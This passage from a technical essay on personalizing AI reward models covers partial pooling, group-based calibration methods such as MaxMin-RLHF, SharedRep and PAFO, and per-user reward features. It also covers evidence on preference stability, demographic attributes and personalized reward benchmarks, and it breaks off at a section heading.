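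So partial pooling is better for Mara than ignoring her data, but worse than relying on it alone. She would have to give more than 32 judgments before the typical estimate favored blunt answers. The error from partial pooling shrinks as she gives more feedback, unlike the pooled model's error, but at 64 judgments it is still about twice the error from her own data alone (0.13 against 0.0625).

In this example, a person would do better with only their own data if their squared distance from the average is more than 2 × 0.25 + 4/n. If people's differences from the average follow a bell curve, this applies to 1.4% of people at 4 judgments, 8% at 16 and 13% at 64, although each of them loses less as the data accumulates. The developer can't just make an exception for these people, because after four judgments someone with unusual tastes looks much like an ordinary person whose choices were unusual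 by chance.

### Partial pooling on real ratings

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) applied partial pooling to the 0–100 ratings of 1,394 PRISM participants. The method fits a baseline and a gain relating each person's ratings to a shared reward model's scores, then moves both toward the population's values. The typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points with one rule for everyone, 23.7 with a separate rule for each person, and 23.3 with partial pooling.

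A person's own rule needed 20 ratings to match the shared one, which is close to the 16 in the example. Partial pooling was ahead from 5 ratings onward. At around 3 ratings it did worse than the shared rule, probably because it has to estimate the weights from the data, while the example assumes the variances are known.

These results mostly reflect how people use the rating scale. Adjusting only the baseline reduced the error by about 7.5%, adjusting only the gain reduced it by 0.7%, and adjusting both reduced it by 8.6%. The correction did not change how often the model correctly predicted which of two answers a person would prefer (68% either way), because a positive gain can't reverse a ranking and all but one of the fitted gains were positive.

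Learning someone's tastes is likely to take more data, because tastes involve more than two numbers. If the example's variance of 0.25 were spread evenly over ten independent tastes, the developer would have to estimate ten numbers from the same choices, and a person's own data would match the pooled estimate only after about 160 judgments.

Raj reports that partial pooling helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. When decisions depend on people with extreme values, Raj recommends a separate audit of minority raters, since the method pulls estimates most strongly toward the average for people with few ratings, who may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. The percentages don't show whether the raters it hurt were the unusual ones. Partial pooling can also do worse than a shared rule for people near the average, because the shared rule already suits them and their own data mainly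 adds noise. An audit should therefore compare errors for people at different distances from the average.

### When the person changes

So far, each person's true value has stayed the same. Suppose instead that Mara's gap differs from its usual level by a random amount each day, with a variance of 0.1. The error of an estimate from a single day is then 4/n + 0.1. Mara would need to make 27 judgments that day for her own estimate to match the pooled estimate's average error, and no amount of data from that day could bring the error below 0.1.

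Spreading Mara's 64 judgments evenly over four days, instead of collecting them all in one, reduces the error from 0.16 to 0.09 because the daily variations partly cancel out. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which used data from over 250 people, also suggests that measuring a stable trait may require more than one session. But if Mara's tastes change permanently, averaging over old sessions won't help, and the developer has to give recent data more weight.

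*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a three-day retest of chatbot preferences, in which people preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If 68% is typical, even a perfect model of people's stable tastes could predict at most about 80% of their choices, since someone who picks an answer 80% of the time will repeat their choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Only ten people took part, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

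A retest like this can't show whether a person's tastes changed or they were undecided. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 people analyzed went against their own usual choice 12–14% of the time in controversial cases and no more than 1% of the time in uncontroversial ones. Choices were less stable when the person's other answers implied that they gave both patients similar priority. Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from close decisions, where a wrong prediction matters least.

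Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible cases, compared with about 73% for models of different people. People are probably more consistent than this small difference suggests, because each same-person model was fitted to only one session's choices, while the models of different people used all their sessions. Even when the researchers simulated someone who followed fixed rules perfectly, the single-session models agreed only 89% of the time.

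Bodily signals can change more over time. Klingelhöfer-Jens, Ehlers and colleagues (2022), in *Robust group- but limited individual-level (longitudinal) reliability*, put 120 people through the same fear-conditioning experiment twice, six months apart. During training, the group's average skin conductance followed a similar course both times. The first set of averages explained 64% of the variation in the second for the danger cue and 76% for the safe cue. For individuals, reliability ranged from 0.03 to 0.61, depending on the measure. In most comparisons, people's responses were no more similar to their own from six months earlier than to other people's. Noise explains only part of this, because a person's responses on odd and even trials within a single session were fairly consistent (correlations of 0.54 to 0.85 for the two cues).

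Other signals are steadier, at least over shorter periods or with stronger stimuli. *Reliability of task-based fMRI in the dorsal horn* describes an experiment with painful heat on two days. Reliability was 0.77 for skin conductance and 0.72 for people's ratings, but only 0.34 for pupil dilation. *Temporal Stability of Neural Markers of Motivated and Voluntary Attention* reports reliabilities above 0.9 for one EEG response to emotional pictures and between 0.56 and 0.79 for another. A developer would have to work out separately for each signal how often to recalibrate.

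Tao and Chen (2026), in *Do Personal Adapters Carry Over Across Sessions?*, directly tested whether old calibration data is still useful. They reused Lee, Kwon and colleagues' two-day motor imagery recordings (left or right hand) of 54 people. For each of three pretrained EEG models, they fitted a small personal adjustment, called an adapter, to 100 trials per person. The table compares the resulting second-day accuracy gains with those of a model shared by everyone.

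| EEG model | Gain from same-day calibration | Gain from first-day calibration | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 1.98 points | 1.64 points | 83% |
| REVE | 2.14 points | 1.31 points | 61% |
| CBraMod | 1.64 points | 0.04 points | under 3% |

With all three models, people's own first-day adapters worked better for them than other people's did. For CBraMod, this was only because other people's adapters reduced accuracy by almost 3 points. Comparing only the adapters would have made CBraMod's first-day calibration look useful when it was no better than the shared model.

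Adding 5, 10 or 20 new trials to the old calibration usually worked less well than a full recalibration, and it made LaBraM 0.9 to 2 points less accurate. Tao and Chen point out that such a small batch may include trials for only one of the two hands.

The loss in accuracy can be much larger. *Enabling Rapid Calibration of BCI Systems that Detect Movement-Related Cortical Potentials* (2026) cites a study of people with cerebral palsy in which decoders were about 75% accurate with same-day calibration, 60% with data from the same person's earlier sessions, and 40–53% with other people's data. But it also cites a system that stayed 75–85% accurate over ten sessions after a single 100-trial calibration.

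Calibration data can also help a developer decide whether a channel is worth using for a particular person. *Cross-Modal Prediction of fNIRS Haemodynamics From Infra-Slow EEG* (2026) used EEG to predict changes in blood oxygen in the brain, after two calibration runs per person. In three groups of participants, people whose predictions were more accurate during calibration tended to have more accurate predictions later (rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.90), but this didn't hold in data from another laboratory. Where this pattern holds, two runs are enough to identify the people who need a different channel.

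## Calibrating by group

Few users will give the dozens of judgments that a reliable personal estimate needs. A developer can instead fit one reward model to a group of similar people. The group supplies far more data than any one member, and if its members are alike, its average is closer to each of them than the population average is.

Researchers can define groups in advance by attributes such as age, gender or country, or they can use the feedback to group people who make similar choices. Only the first method works for a new user who hasn't judged anything yet, because the second needs at least a few judgments from each person.

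The benefit of calibrating by group depends on how much of the variation in people's preferences is between groups. In the earlier example, people's preferences for sympathetic answers had a variance of 0.25, which was also the expected squared error of the pooled estimate. If group membership accounts for half of that variance and the group is large, using the group's average halves the error to 0.125. Partial pooling needed 16 judgments from the person to reach the same error. If membership accounts for only 1% of the variance, the error falls only to 0.2475.

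### Two groups that differ by 0.2

Suppose older and younger users are equally numerous and differ slightly in how much they favor sympathetic answers over blunt ones. The score gap between the two kinds of answer averages 0.1 among older users and −0.1 among younger ones, and within each group it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The variance across all users is then 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, and age accounts for about 1% of it.

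If researchers could measure the gaps of 10,000 people precisely, the difference between the age groups would be ten times its standard error. They could truthfully report that older and younger users want different things. But if a developer then sent sympathetic answers to older users and blunt ones to younger users, only 54% of people would get the kind they prefer, compared with 50% if everyone got the same kind.

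Knowing someone's age lowers the expected squared error from 1.01 to 1.00. Watching that person choose once between a sympathetic and a blunt answer lowers it to about 0.84, a reduction roughly 17 times as large. If the group averages were 1.1 and 0.9, both groups would get sympathetic answers with or without the age label.

The other 46% are a minority inside their own group. More data from the group wouldn't help them, just as more pooled data didn't help Karl, who prefers blunt answers.

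### Does membership predict the individual?

The ecological fallacy is a risk with annotators too. White annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic groups help predict how individuals label toxic comments, using 111,780 labels from 5,002 people in the United States. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each annotator. A second version added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. A third added the same layers but assigned people to the groups at random.

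The real groups did no better than the random ones. Scores range from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels. For men, the model scored 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women, it scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. No difference was statistically significant for any attribute.

However, the basic model had already learned from about 17 labels per annotator, so the result suggests that demographics add little once a developer has some data from the person. The result doesn't show whether demographics help with a new user, the case where declared groups are most attractive.

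A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), tested new users too. It combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with the same kind of output layer that reward models use. They gave it either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

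For annotators who also appeared in the training data, the demographic details improved predictions somewhat. The ID number improved predictions much more, and adding the details to the ID made no substantial difference. For new annotators, the details gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the improvement for annotators in the training data mainly to those with a unique combination of attributes, which worked like an ID. The same may have happened in Fleisig and colleagues' data.

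This is fairly strong evidence against using a standard set of demographic questions for general-purpose predictions, but weaker evidence against using groups that are directly relevant to the content. The 2023 paper cites earlier work in which LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic, and predicts that group layers will help more in such cases. In the student-aid example, family income would be very informative because it largely determines who needs the information.

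### When a group loses by supplying its data

Using a group attribute can also make predictions worse for some of the people who supply it. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained two models to screen for sleep apnea, one with age and sex as group attributes and one without.

| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
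|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Overall error fell, but error rose for young men and older women. The increase for young men is only one or two people, so this table alone would be weak evidence. Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested six clinical datasets, and in four of them the usual way of adding attributes made predictions significantly worse for at least one group. They used a 10% significance level, so some of these results may be due to chance.

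The harm can come from how a model combines attributes. In an example from the paper, all 25 young men and all 25 older women are ill, while all 24 young women and all 27 older men are healthy. A model that does not use age or sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. A simple personalized model starts from a score b for older men, adds y for being young and f for being female, and classifies a person as ill if the total is positive.

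The model classifies older men correctly only if b < 0, and young men and older women correctly only if b + y > 0 and b + f > 0. Adding the last two conditions gives 2b + y + f > 0, so a young woman's score, b + y + f, must be greater than −b, which is positive. The model therefore classifies every young woman as ill. Its errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 are young women whom the simpler model classified correctly.

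A separate model for each combination of attributes would fix this, but it would lose the main advantage of groups, which is that they have more data. Two genders, six age bands, five levels of education and five regions make 300 combinations. If the 3,603 people in the Community Alignment dataset were spread evenly over them, each group would have about 12 people. In one of the clinical datasets, separate models increased the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%.

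Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two checks for models that use group attributes, which are that each group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would without the attributes, and that no group should get better predictions by claiming to be another. A model for patients with kidney injury failed the second check because men whose race was recorded as "other" would have received more accurate predictions by reporting a different race. Developers can run both checks by training one extra model without the attributes, and use that model for any group that the attributes harm.

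Asking people for personal attributes puts them at risk even when it improves predictions. A leaked HIV status can do serious damage, so Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest not asking for such information to make predictions unless it demonstrably helps. The developer still needs it from some people to check how well the model works for each group, and should tell them that this is the reason for asking.

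A developer can guess the attribute from a person's writing or behavior instead of asking, but this takes away the person's choice to withhold it. Wrong guesses also make the label less informative. If a developer guesses age correctly 80% of the time in the earlier example, the difference between the guessed groups shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12, and the share of variance the grouping accounts for falls from 1% to about 0.4%.

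### Finding groups and training for the worst-off

Grouping people by their choices avoids the need for demographic questions. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this in four steps:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each.
2. Each person joins the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices.
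3. The developer refits each reward model to its current members' choices, then repeats the second step until the groups settle.
4. During reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise it.

The final step looks for the chatbot that maximizes

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the starting chatbot)

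The researchers tested the method with annotators simulated by GPT-4, and it placed all users in the correct group after four rounds. They also showed that a pooled reward model can predict a small group's choices poorly. When two groups were equally large, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

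The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained chatbot's answers to those of the starting model. The two numbers are for the two groups in each pair. MaxMin's groups were the same size, so the fairest comparison is with the pooled model trained on groups of equal size.

| Pair of groups | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10 to 1 | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% | 57.5% and 60.0% |
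| P2 | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% |
| P3 | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

MaxMin was better for both groups in all three pairs, but the test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. *MPO* (2025) says the method takes a lot of compute and its training can be unstable.

The method also trains a single chatbot for everyone. In a smaller experiment, most simulated users wanted positive movie reviews and the rest wanted short ones, and MaxMin produced reviews that were both short and positive. But a single answer can't satisfy both Karl, who wants bluntness, and another user who wants sympathy.

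Finding the worst-off group requires a common scale for rewards, which comparisons don't provide. Adding 100 to all of one group's scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged, but that group would no longer look worst off. In the student-aid example, high-income students lose 1 from the information and low-income students gain 10. The lowest reward is −1 with the information and 0 without it, so MaxMin would leave it out. If the developer instead measured each group's loss relative to its own best answer, MaxMin would include the information roughly 91% of the time.

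### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin fits each group's reward model only to that group's data, so a small group's model is unreliable. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the movie-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the two groups did similarly well under MaxMin only once the minority share reached about 20%. In theory, the bound on the error in a group's reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with 1% of the data has a bound ten times as large as it would with all of the data.

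Their alternative, SharedRep, learns some of the reward model from everybody:

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u

Here φ is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from prompt x and answer y. The matrix B reduces them to a few shared traits, such as brevity or correctness, and w_u contains the weights group u gives those traits. All groups contribute to learning B, so the minority's data only has to determine a few weights (2 for reviews and 16 for math problems). The chatbot is then trained for the worst-off group, as before.

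In the new tests, simulated majorities wanted short reviews and mostly short math solutions. The minorities wanted mostly positive reviews and math solutions with guiding questions. The table shows how well the trained chatbots satisfied the minorities. A chatbot trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on math.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
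|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On math, MaxMin did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the model could learn about brevity and correctness from the majority's data but not about guiding questions. MaxMin's math scores rose and fell irregularly as the minority grew, so the exact crossover point is uncertain. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer knows which group each person belongs to, although they suggest using MaxMin's clustering when this information is missing.

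### A reward model that needs no group label

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, use groups to improve a reward model that can give different users different scores. Its input includes a user ID and some of the user's past choices, but no group label. The groups are only needed in training:

1. The developer trains a personalized reward model on everyone. Because most of the data comes from the majority, this model serves as the majority specialist.
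2. The developer makes a copy and trains it further on a minority group's data, which produces a minority specialist.
3. For each comparison in the data, the specialist for that user's group predicts how likely the user is to prefer each answer.
4. A final model, starting as a copy of a minority specialist, learns to match both these predictions and the users' actual choices.

Learning from another model's predictions is called distillation. The researchers tested PAFO on two datasets. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support in the population. In DSP, it is three types of user, each making up 5%. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly.

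| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalized | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalized, with extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Most of the improvement over the pooled model comes from personalization. PAFO adds less than five percentage points for minorities, and less than two compared with giving their data extra weight. Its clearer advantage is that it helps minorities without making results worse for the majority. On DSP, extra weight lowered the majority's result by two points, while PAFO slightly improved on the personalized model for both groups.

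The specialist's scores show how much accuracy PAFO still lacks for minorities. On Personal-LLM, PAFO achieves less than a third of the specialist's gain over the personalized model. One difficulty may be that people with rare preferences needn't resemble each other. Someone who dislikes long answers and someone who dislikes jokes can both be in the bottom 15%, so a minority specialist has to average over their preferences.

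### How much data makes groups worthwhile

In robotics, regulation is another reason to use a few groups. US regulators require software validation and clinical evidence for medical exoskeletons, so a manufacturer can't easily get a separate controller approved for every patient. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes PREC, which trains one controller for each of a small number of groups.

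PREC first learns to represent movements by predicting what the robot's body will do next. This step pools everyone's recordings but ignores their ratings, so mistaken ratings can't affect it. PREC then sorts users into groups and fits a reward model to each group's "good" and "bad" labels, much as MaxMin does. Each group's model also uses everyone else's labels at 5% of the normal weight, so that a small group's model doesn't depend on very few people. PREC then trains one controller with each reward model.

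The test used 30 scripted users and four simulated walking robots. The users gave different weights to three qualities, such as stable posture or energy efficiency, and each labeled 50 short movements. A silhouette score measures how well separated groups are, with 1 as the maximum. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternatives 0.62. With five groups, it scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27. The alternatives estimated each user's tastes from very noisy information before grouping the estimates.

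For one of the robots, the researchers also varied the number of labels per user. With 10 to 50 labels, group controllers gave users clearly more of what they wanted on average than a shared controller or individual ones. With 500 labels, individual controllers were best on average. The shared controller did surprisingly well for the worst-off 30% of users when labels were scarce, but fell behind with more labels. These results support the basic argument for groups, though 50 labels from a scripted user who rates only three qualities are probably more informative than 50 from a person.

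The evidence from real people is much less encouraging so far. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) took 21 people who had compared summaries and sorted them into two groups. A pooled reward model predicted 52.1% of choices, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. The paper reports no significance test and doesn't give the pooled model's accuracy for each group separately. Since even the best model was barely better than guessing, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the groups were real.

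### Borrowing from people with similar reactions

A developer could calibrate a new user's decoder for bodily signals with data from similar people. Kollia (2016) tried an early version of this in *Personalization Effect on Emotion Recognition from Physiological Data*, using recordings of brain activity, heartbeat, skin conductance and other signals from 32 people as they watched 40 music videos. For each person, the method selected others who had rated the videos similarly, and combined by vote the predictions of decoders trained on their data.

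The votes were correct 62.6% of the time on whether a video felt pleasant and 56.2% of the time on whether it felt exciting. Decoders trained on the person's own data reached about 65% on both, although the two tests may have scored answers slightly differently. Other people's data therefore worked nearly as well as personal data for pleasantness, but not for excitement. In a harder test with four emotional categories, using data only from similar people instead of everyone reduced the error from 60.8% to 58.9%.

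Individual results varied widely. For excitement, accuracy ranged from 13% to 88%, so the borrowed decoders were wrong 87% of the time for at least one person.

Kollia grouped people by their ratings, not by how their bodies react. Cho, whose signal falls when she likes something, could give every video the same rating as Ana, whose signal rises. The method would put them in the same group and use Ana's decoder for Cho, which would interpret her liking as disliking and her disliking as liking. To group people by the direction of their gain, a developer would need to compare each person's signals with their ratings of the same items. Those data would be enough to start calibrating for that person directly.

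## Calibrating for each person

With enough feedback from one person, a developer can fit a reward model to that person without assigning them to a group. The main designs differ in how much of the model is specific to each user rather than shared.

### Separate models, shared models and examples

The simplest design trains a separate reward model for each user on only that user's choices, so other people can't outvote the user. But each model then has to learn from one person's choices even the preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting an answer to address the question.

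Another design keeps one model for everyone and adds a user vector, a list of numbers that describes the user. Training adjusts the vectors and the model together. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, test a version that maximizes

α × log P(choice | this user) + (1 − α) × log P(choice | generic user)

The generic-user term makes the model learn what people have in common, and α sets how much the individual counts.

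Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, split the score into shared features and personal weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

A network learns the d features φ from everyone's choices, and each user u has d weights. People only have to choose between answers, so they needn't be able to explain their criteria. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights. (SharedRep used a similar formula for groups.)

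Lee and colleagues' version requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so it can't represent Karl's dislike of sympathy as a negative weight and needs a separate feature for bluntness. Their method also estimates its uncertainty about each user, gives more influence to examples with less uncertain interpretations, and can place a new user in one pass without any fitting.

A developer can also adapt a model without changing its parameters, by putting a few of the user's past choices into the prompt. This is called in-context learning. Meta-learning trains a model for this task by having it predict some of a user's choices from a few others, repeated across many users. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) does this with a small added module that reads the examples as lists of numbers.

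Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple in-context model can predict the wrong probabilities for an unfamiliar user even with unlimited examples. Their model averages the user's past choices and multiplies that average by numbers it learned from earlier users. Suppose each pair of answers differs by 1 in a single feature, and we count each choice as +1 or −1. A user with a weight of 1 then has an average of 0.46, and a user with a weight of 4 has an average of 0.96. A multiplier that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 turns 0.96 into 2.1 instead of 4, so the model underestimates strong preferences.

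Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough and propose adding response time, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. But their proof covers only a one-layer model with a restricted form. The choices do contain the missing information, because ordinary logistic regression can recover a weight of 4 from enough of them. People also differ in their baseline response times. Karl reads fast, so a system that ignored these differences would overestimate how strongly he feels about everything.

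### Fitting one user by hand

Suppose the network has learned two features, sympathy and detail, each of which is either 0 or 1. The new user, Mara, mildly prefers blunt answers. She judges ten pairs that differ only in sympathy and picks the sympathetic answer four times. She then judges ten pairs that differ only in detail and picks the detailed answer eight times.

For the pairs that differ in sympathy, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of σ(w_sympathy), and the best weight makes this equal to the observed 40%:

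w_sympathy = ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

w_detail = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

Mara's reward model is therefore

r = −0.41 × sympathy + 1.39 × detail

The model can score pairs of a kind she has never judged. It gives a sympathetic, detailed answer a score of 0.98 and a blunt, short one a score of 0, so it predicts that she will choose the sympathetic one σ(0.98) = 73% of the time. A blunt, detailed answer scores highest for her, at 1.39.

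When pairs differ in several features at once, a computer finds the weights by logistic regression. After each choice, it can move every weight by

step size × (outcome − predicted probability) × difference in the feature

If Mara picks the sympathetic, detailed answer, the prediction was too low by 0.27. With a step size of 0.1, both of her weights rise by 0.027. The developer can't tell from this one choice whether she liked the sympathy or the detail, and needs other pairs to separate them.

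If Karl picks the blunt answer in all ten pairs, his best-fitting weight is ln(0 / 1), which is minus infinity. Partial pooling prevents this by moving his estimate toward the population average. If the population's weights have an average of 1 and a variance of 0.25, as in the earlier example, his estimated weight is −0.15. The model would still predict a 46% chance that he picks the sympathetic answer.

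Barreto and colleagues tested their method on scripted users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. With ten comparisons from a new user, their model predicted about 70% of that user's choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o received the same ten comparisons in their prompts and did no better than chance. Barreto's model adapted well with 30 comparisons, and more helped only slightly. Scripted users never contradict themselves, though, so real people would probably need to give more than 30.

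### Whose choices shape the features

The weights can only combine features that the network has learned. Barreto and colleagues show this by refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model, which had never distinguished between raters, to each new user. The refitted model did no better than the original. A developer therefore needs to train the features on data that identifies who made each choice, and can't just add personal weights afterward.

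More raters help more than additional choices from the same raters. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. With many raters, this limit is roughly proportional to

√((variation within raters / n + variation between raters) / m)

where m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. Increasing n shrinks only the first term, so even unlimited data from 20 raters leaves a gap. For a fixed number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when each comes from a different rater. In practice, each rater has to judge enough pairs to reveal something about their own weights, so developers have to compromise.

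The raters also need to differ in how much they value one feature relative to another. If everyone in the training data likes sympathy as much as detail, their choices depend only on the sum of the two, and a network that counted some of the sympathy as detail would predict those choices equally well. It would predict Mara's choices poorly, because she wants one without the other.

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proves a version of this idea for a system that alternates between answering users and refitting its reward model. The result concerns regret, the value users lose when the system's top-ranked answer isn't their best one. If the users' weights span every direction in the features that could change someone's best answer, total regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how long the system runs. Without that diversity, total regret under any method in a broad class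 grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

One sufficient check is to multiply each user's weights by one another, average the resulting tables over users, and see whether the average table can be inverted. Two users with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) give

[2.5 2.5; 2.5 2.5]

which has a determinant of zero and can't be inverted. Users with weights (1, 1) and (−1, 1) give [1 0; 0 1], which can.

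The theorem may be weaker than it looks. It covers a fixed set of users who all supply data, and it assumes that each person's best answer beats the runner-up by a minimum margin. Under these assumptions, models whose scores nearly match for every user also choose the same best answers, so it is hard to see how the diversity condition could fail. Kang's companion result for data collected in advance doesn't list diversity as an assumption. The main simulation used only a diverse population. The best reason to want diverse raters is still the one Mara illustrates, which concerns people who weren't in the training data.

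People can share data without having identical reward functions. *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (2026) measures the distance between two users by how differently they would choose the best answer from a set of candidates. The distance is zero whenever two users rank the candidates in the same order, so users whose preferences differ only in strength can pool their data.

### Eight methods on three datasets

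Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets, chosen to cover different amounts of disagreement. The methods included an ordinary pooled reward model, separate models, the user-vector model described above, GPO, and a language model that received three of the user's most relevant past choices in its prompt.

| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 personas | 5 annotators | 8 reward models |
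| Pairs on which anyone disagrees | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often the majority label matches a given user | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

TL;DR consists of summaries of Reddit posts, and its five users are the people who labeled the most. The majority label already matched each of them more than 80% of the time, so a personal model could improve little on it. All the methods performed similarly except the one that put examples in the prompt, which did worst on all three datasets and performed close to chance.

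Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS, whose personas have deliberately opposed tastes. When users disagreed strongly, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. The user-vector model had the best average accuracy on every dataset, up to 6% above separate models. GPO and a version that added the user's ID to the prompt failed to learn the opposed tastes, even with more data.

Averages hid the results for one user in Personal-LLM, whose choices matched the majority label only 33% of the time. This is a minority user, someone who agrees with the majority less often than chance. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, a separate model captured them, and the user-vector model captured them only partly, despite its higher average accuracy. Sharing data across users therefore makes a model less accurate for those who differ most from the rest, and PAFO's minority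 specialists are one attempt to reduce this loss.

Dong and colleagues tested methods for new users on Personal-LLM, using 30, 100 and 300 comparisons per person. GPO was nearly as accurate as separate models trained on about 100,000 comparisons. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the pooled model. There were only eight existing users, so the best match may not have been very similar to the new user.

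Two of the three datasets are synthetic. The P-SOUPS users are personas, and each Personal-LLM user is an existing reward model, so its minority user isn't a person. Synthetic users, like scripted ones, never contradict themselves. The only dataset with real people is also the one on which personalization achieved little, but its five busy annotators can't represent the public. Dong and colleagues therefore provide good evidence about how the methods respond to disagreement, but little about how much real users would gain.

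### The personalization tax

Dong and colleagues also took a reward model already trained to recognize safe and well-reasoned answers and fine-tuned copies of it on individual users' choices. They tested the copies on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for which the better answer doesn't depend on the user. Fine-tuning on TL;DR barely changed the scores. Fine-tuning on P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM made the copies better at predicting their users' choices but worse at judging safety and reasoning, with losses of up to 20%, which they call the personalization tax.

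The stable TL;DR scores suggest that fine-tuning doesn't always cause the loss. Fitting a model to unusual choices probably overwrites part of what the model had learned about good answers in general. If so, keeping safety in a shared score that personal feedback can't change would help. The test covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how much less safe a chatbot trained with them would be.

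### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well existing reward models judge personal preferences. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of things that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered them and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the second kind about 1.5.

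No reward model chose the right answer more than 76% of the time in any subject area. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 72–76%. Existing personalized reward models, fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter language model, scored 49–68%. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

In the main test, the models received no information about the user, so a score of 76% measures how well a model guesses what a stranger wants. The right answers were also somewhat better in general, with helpfulness ratings 0.4 to 0.7 points higher, which may explain some of the models' success.

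Adding ten items from the user's history to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate, since they have never learned to use such material. Ma and colleagues trained a second model to convert the history into a list of the user's likely wishes. With that list, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often exceeded their original scores. When they received the user's true wishes, their accuracy was nearly perfect. Working out what a person wants therefore seems harder than judging whether an answer provides it.

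### More accurate scores, similar answers

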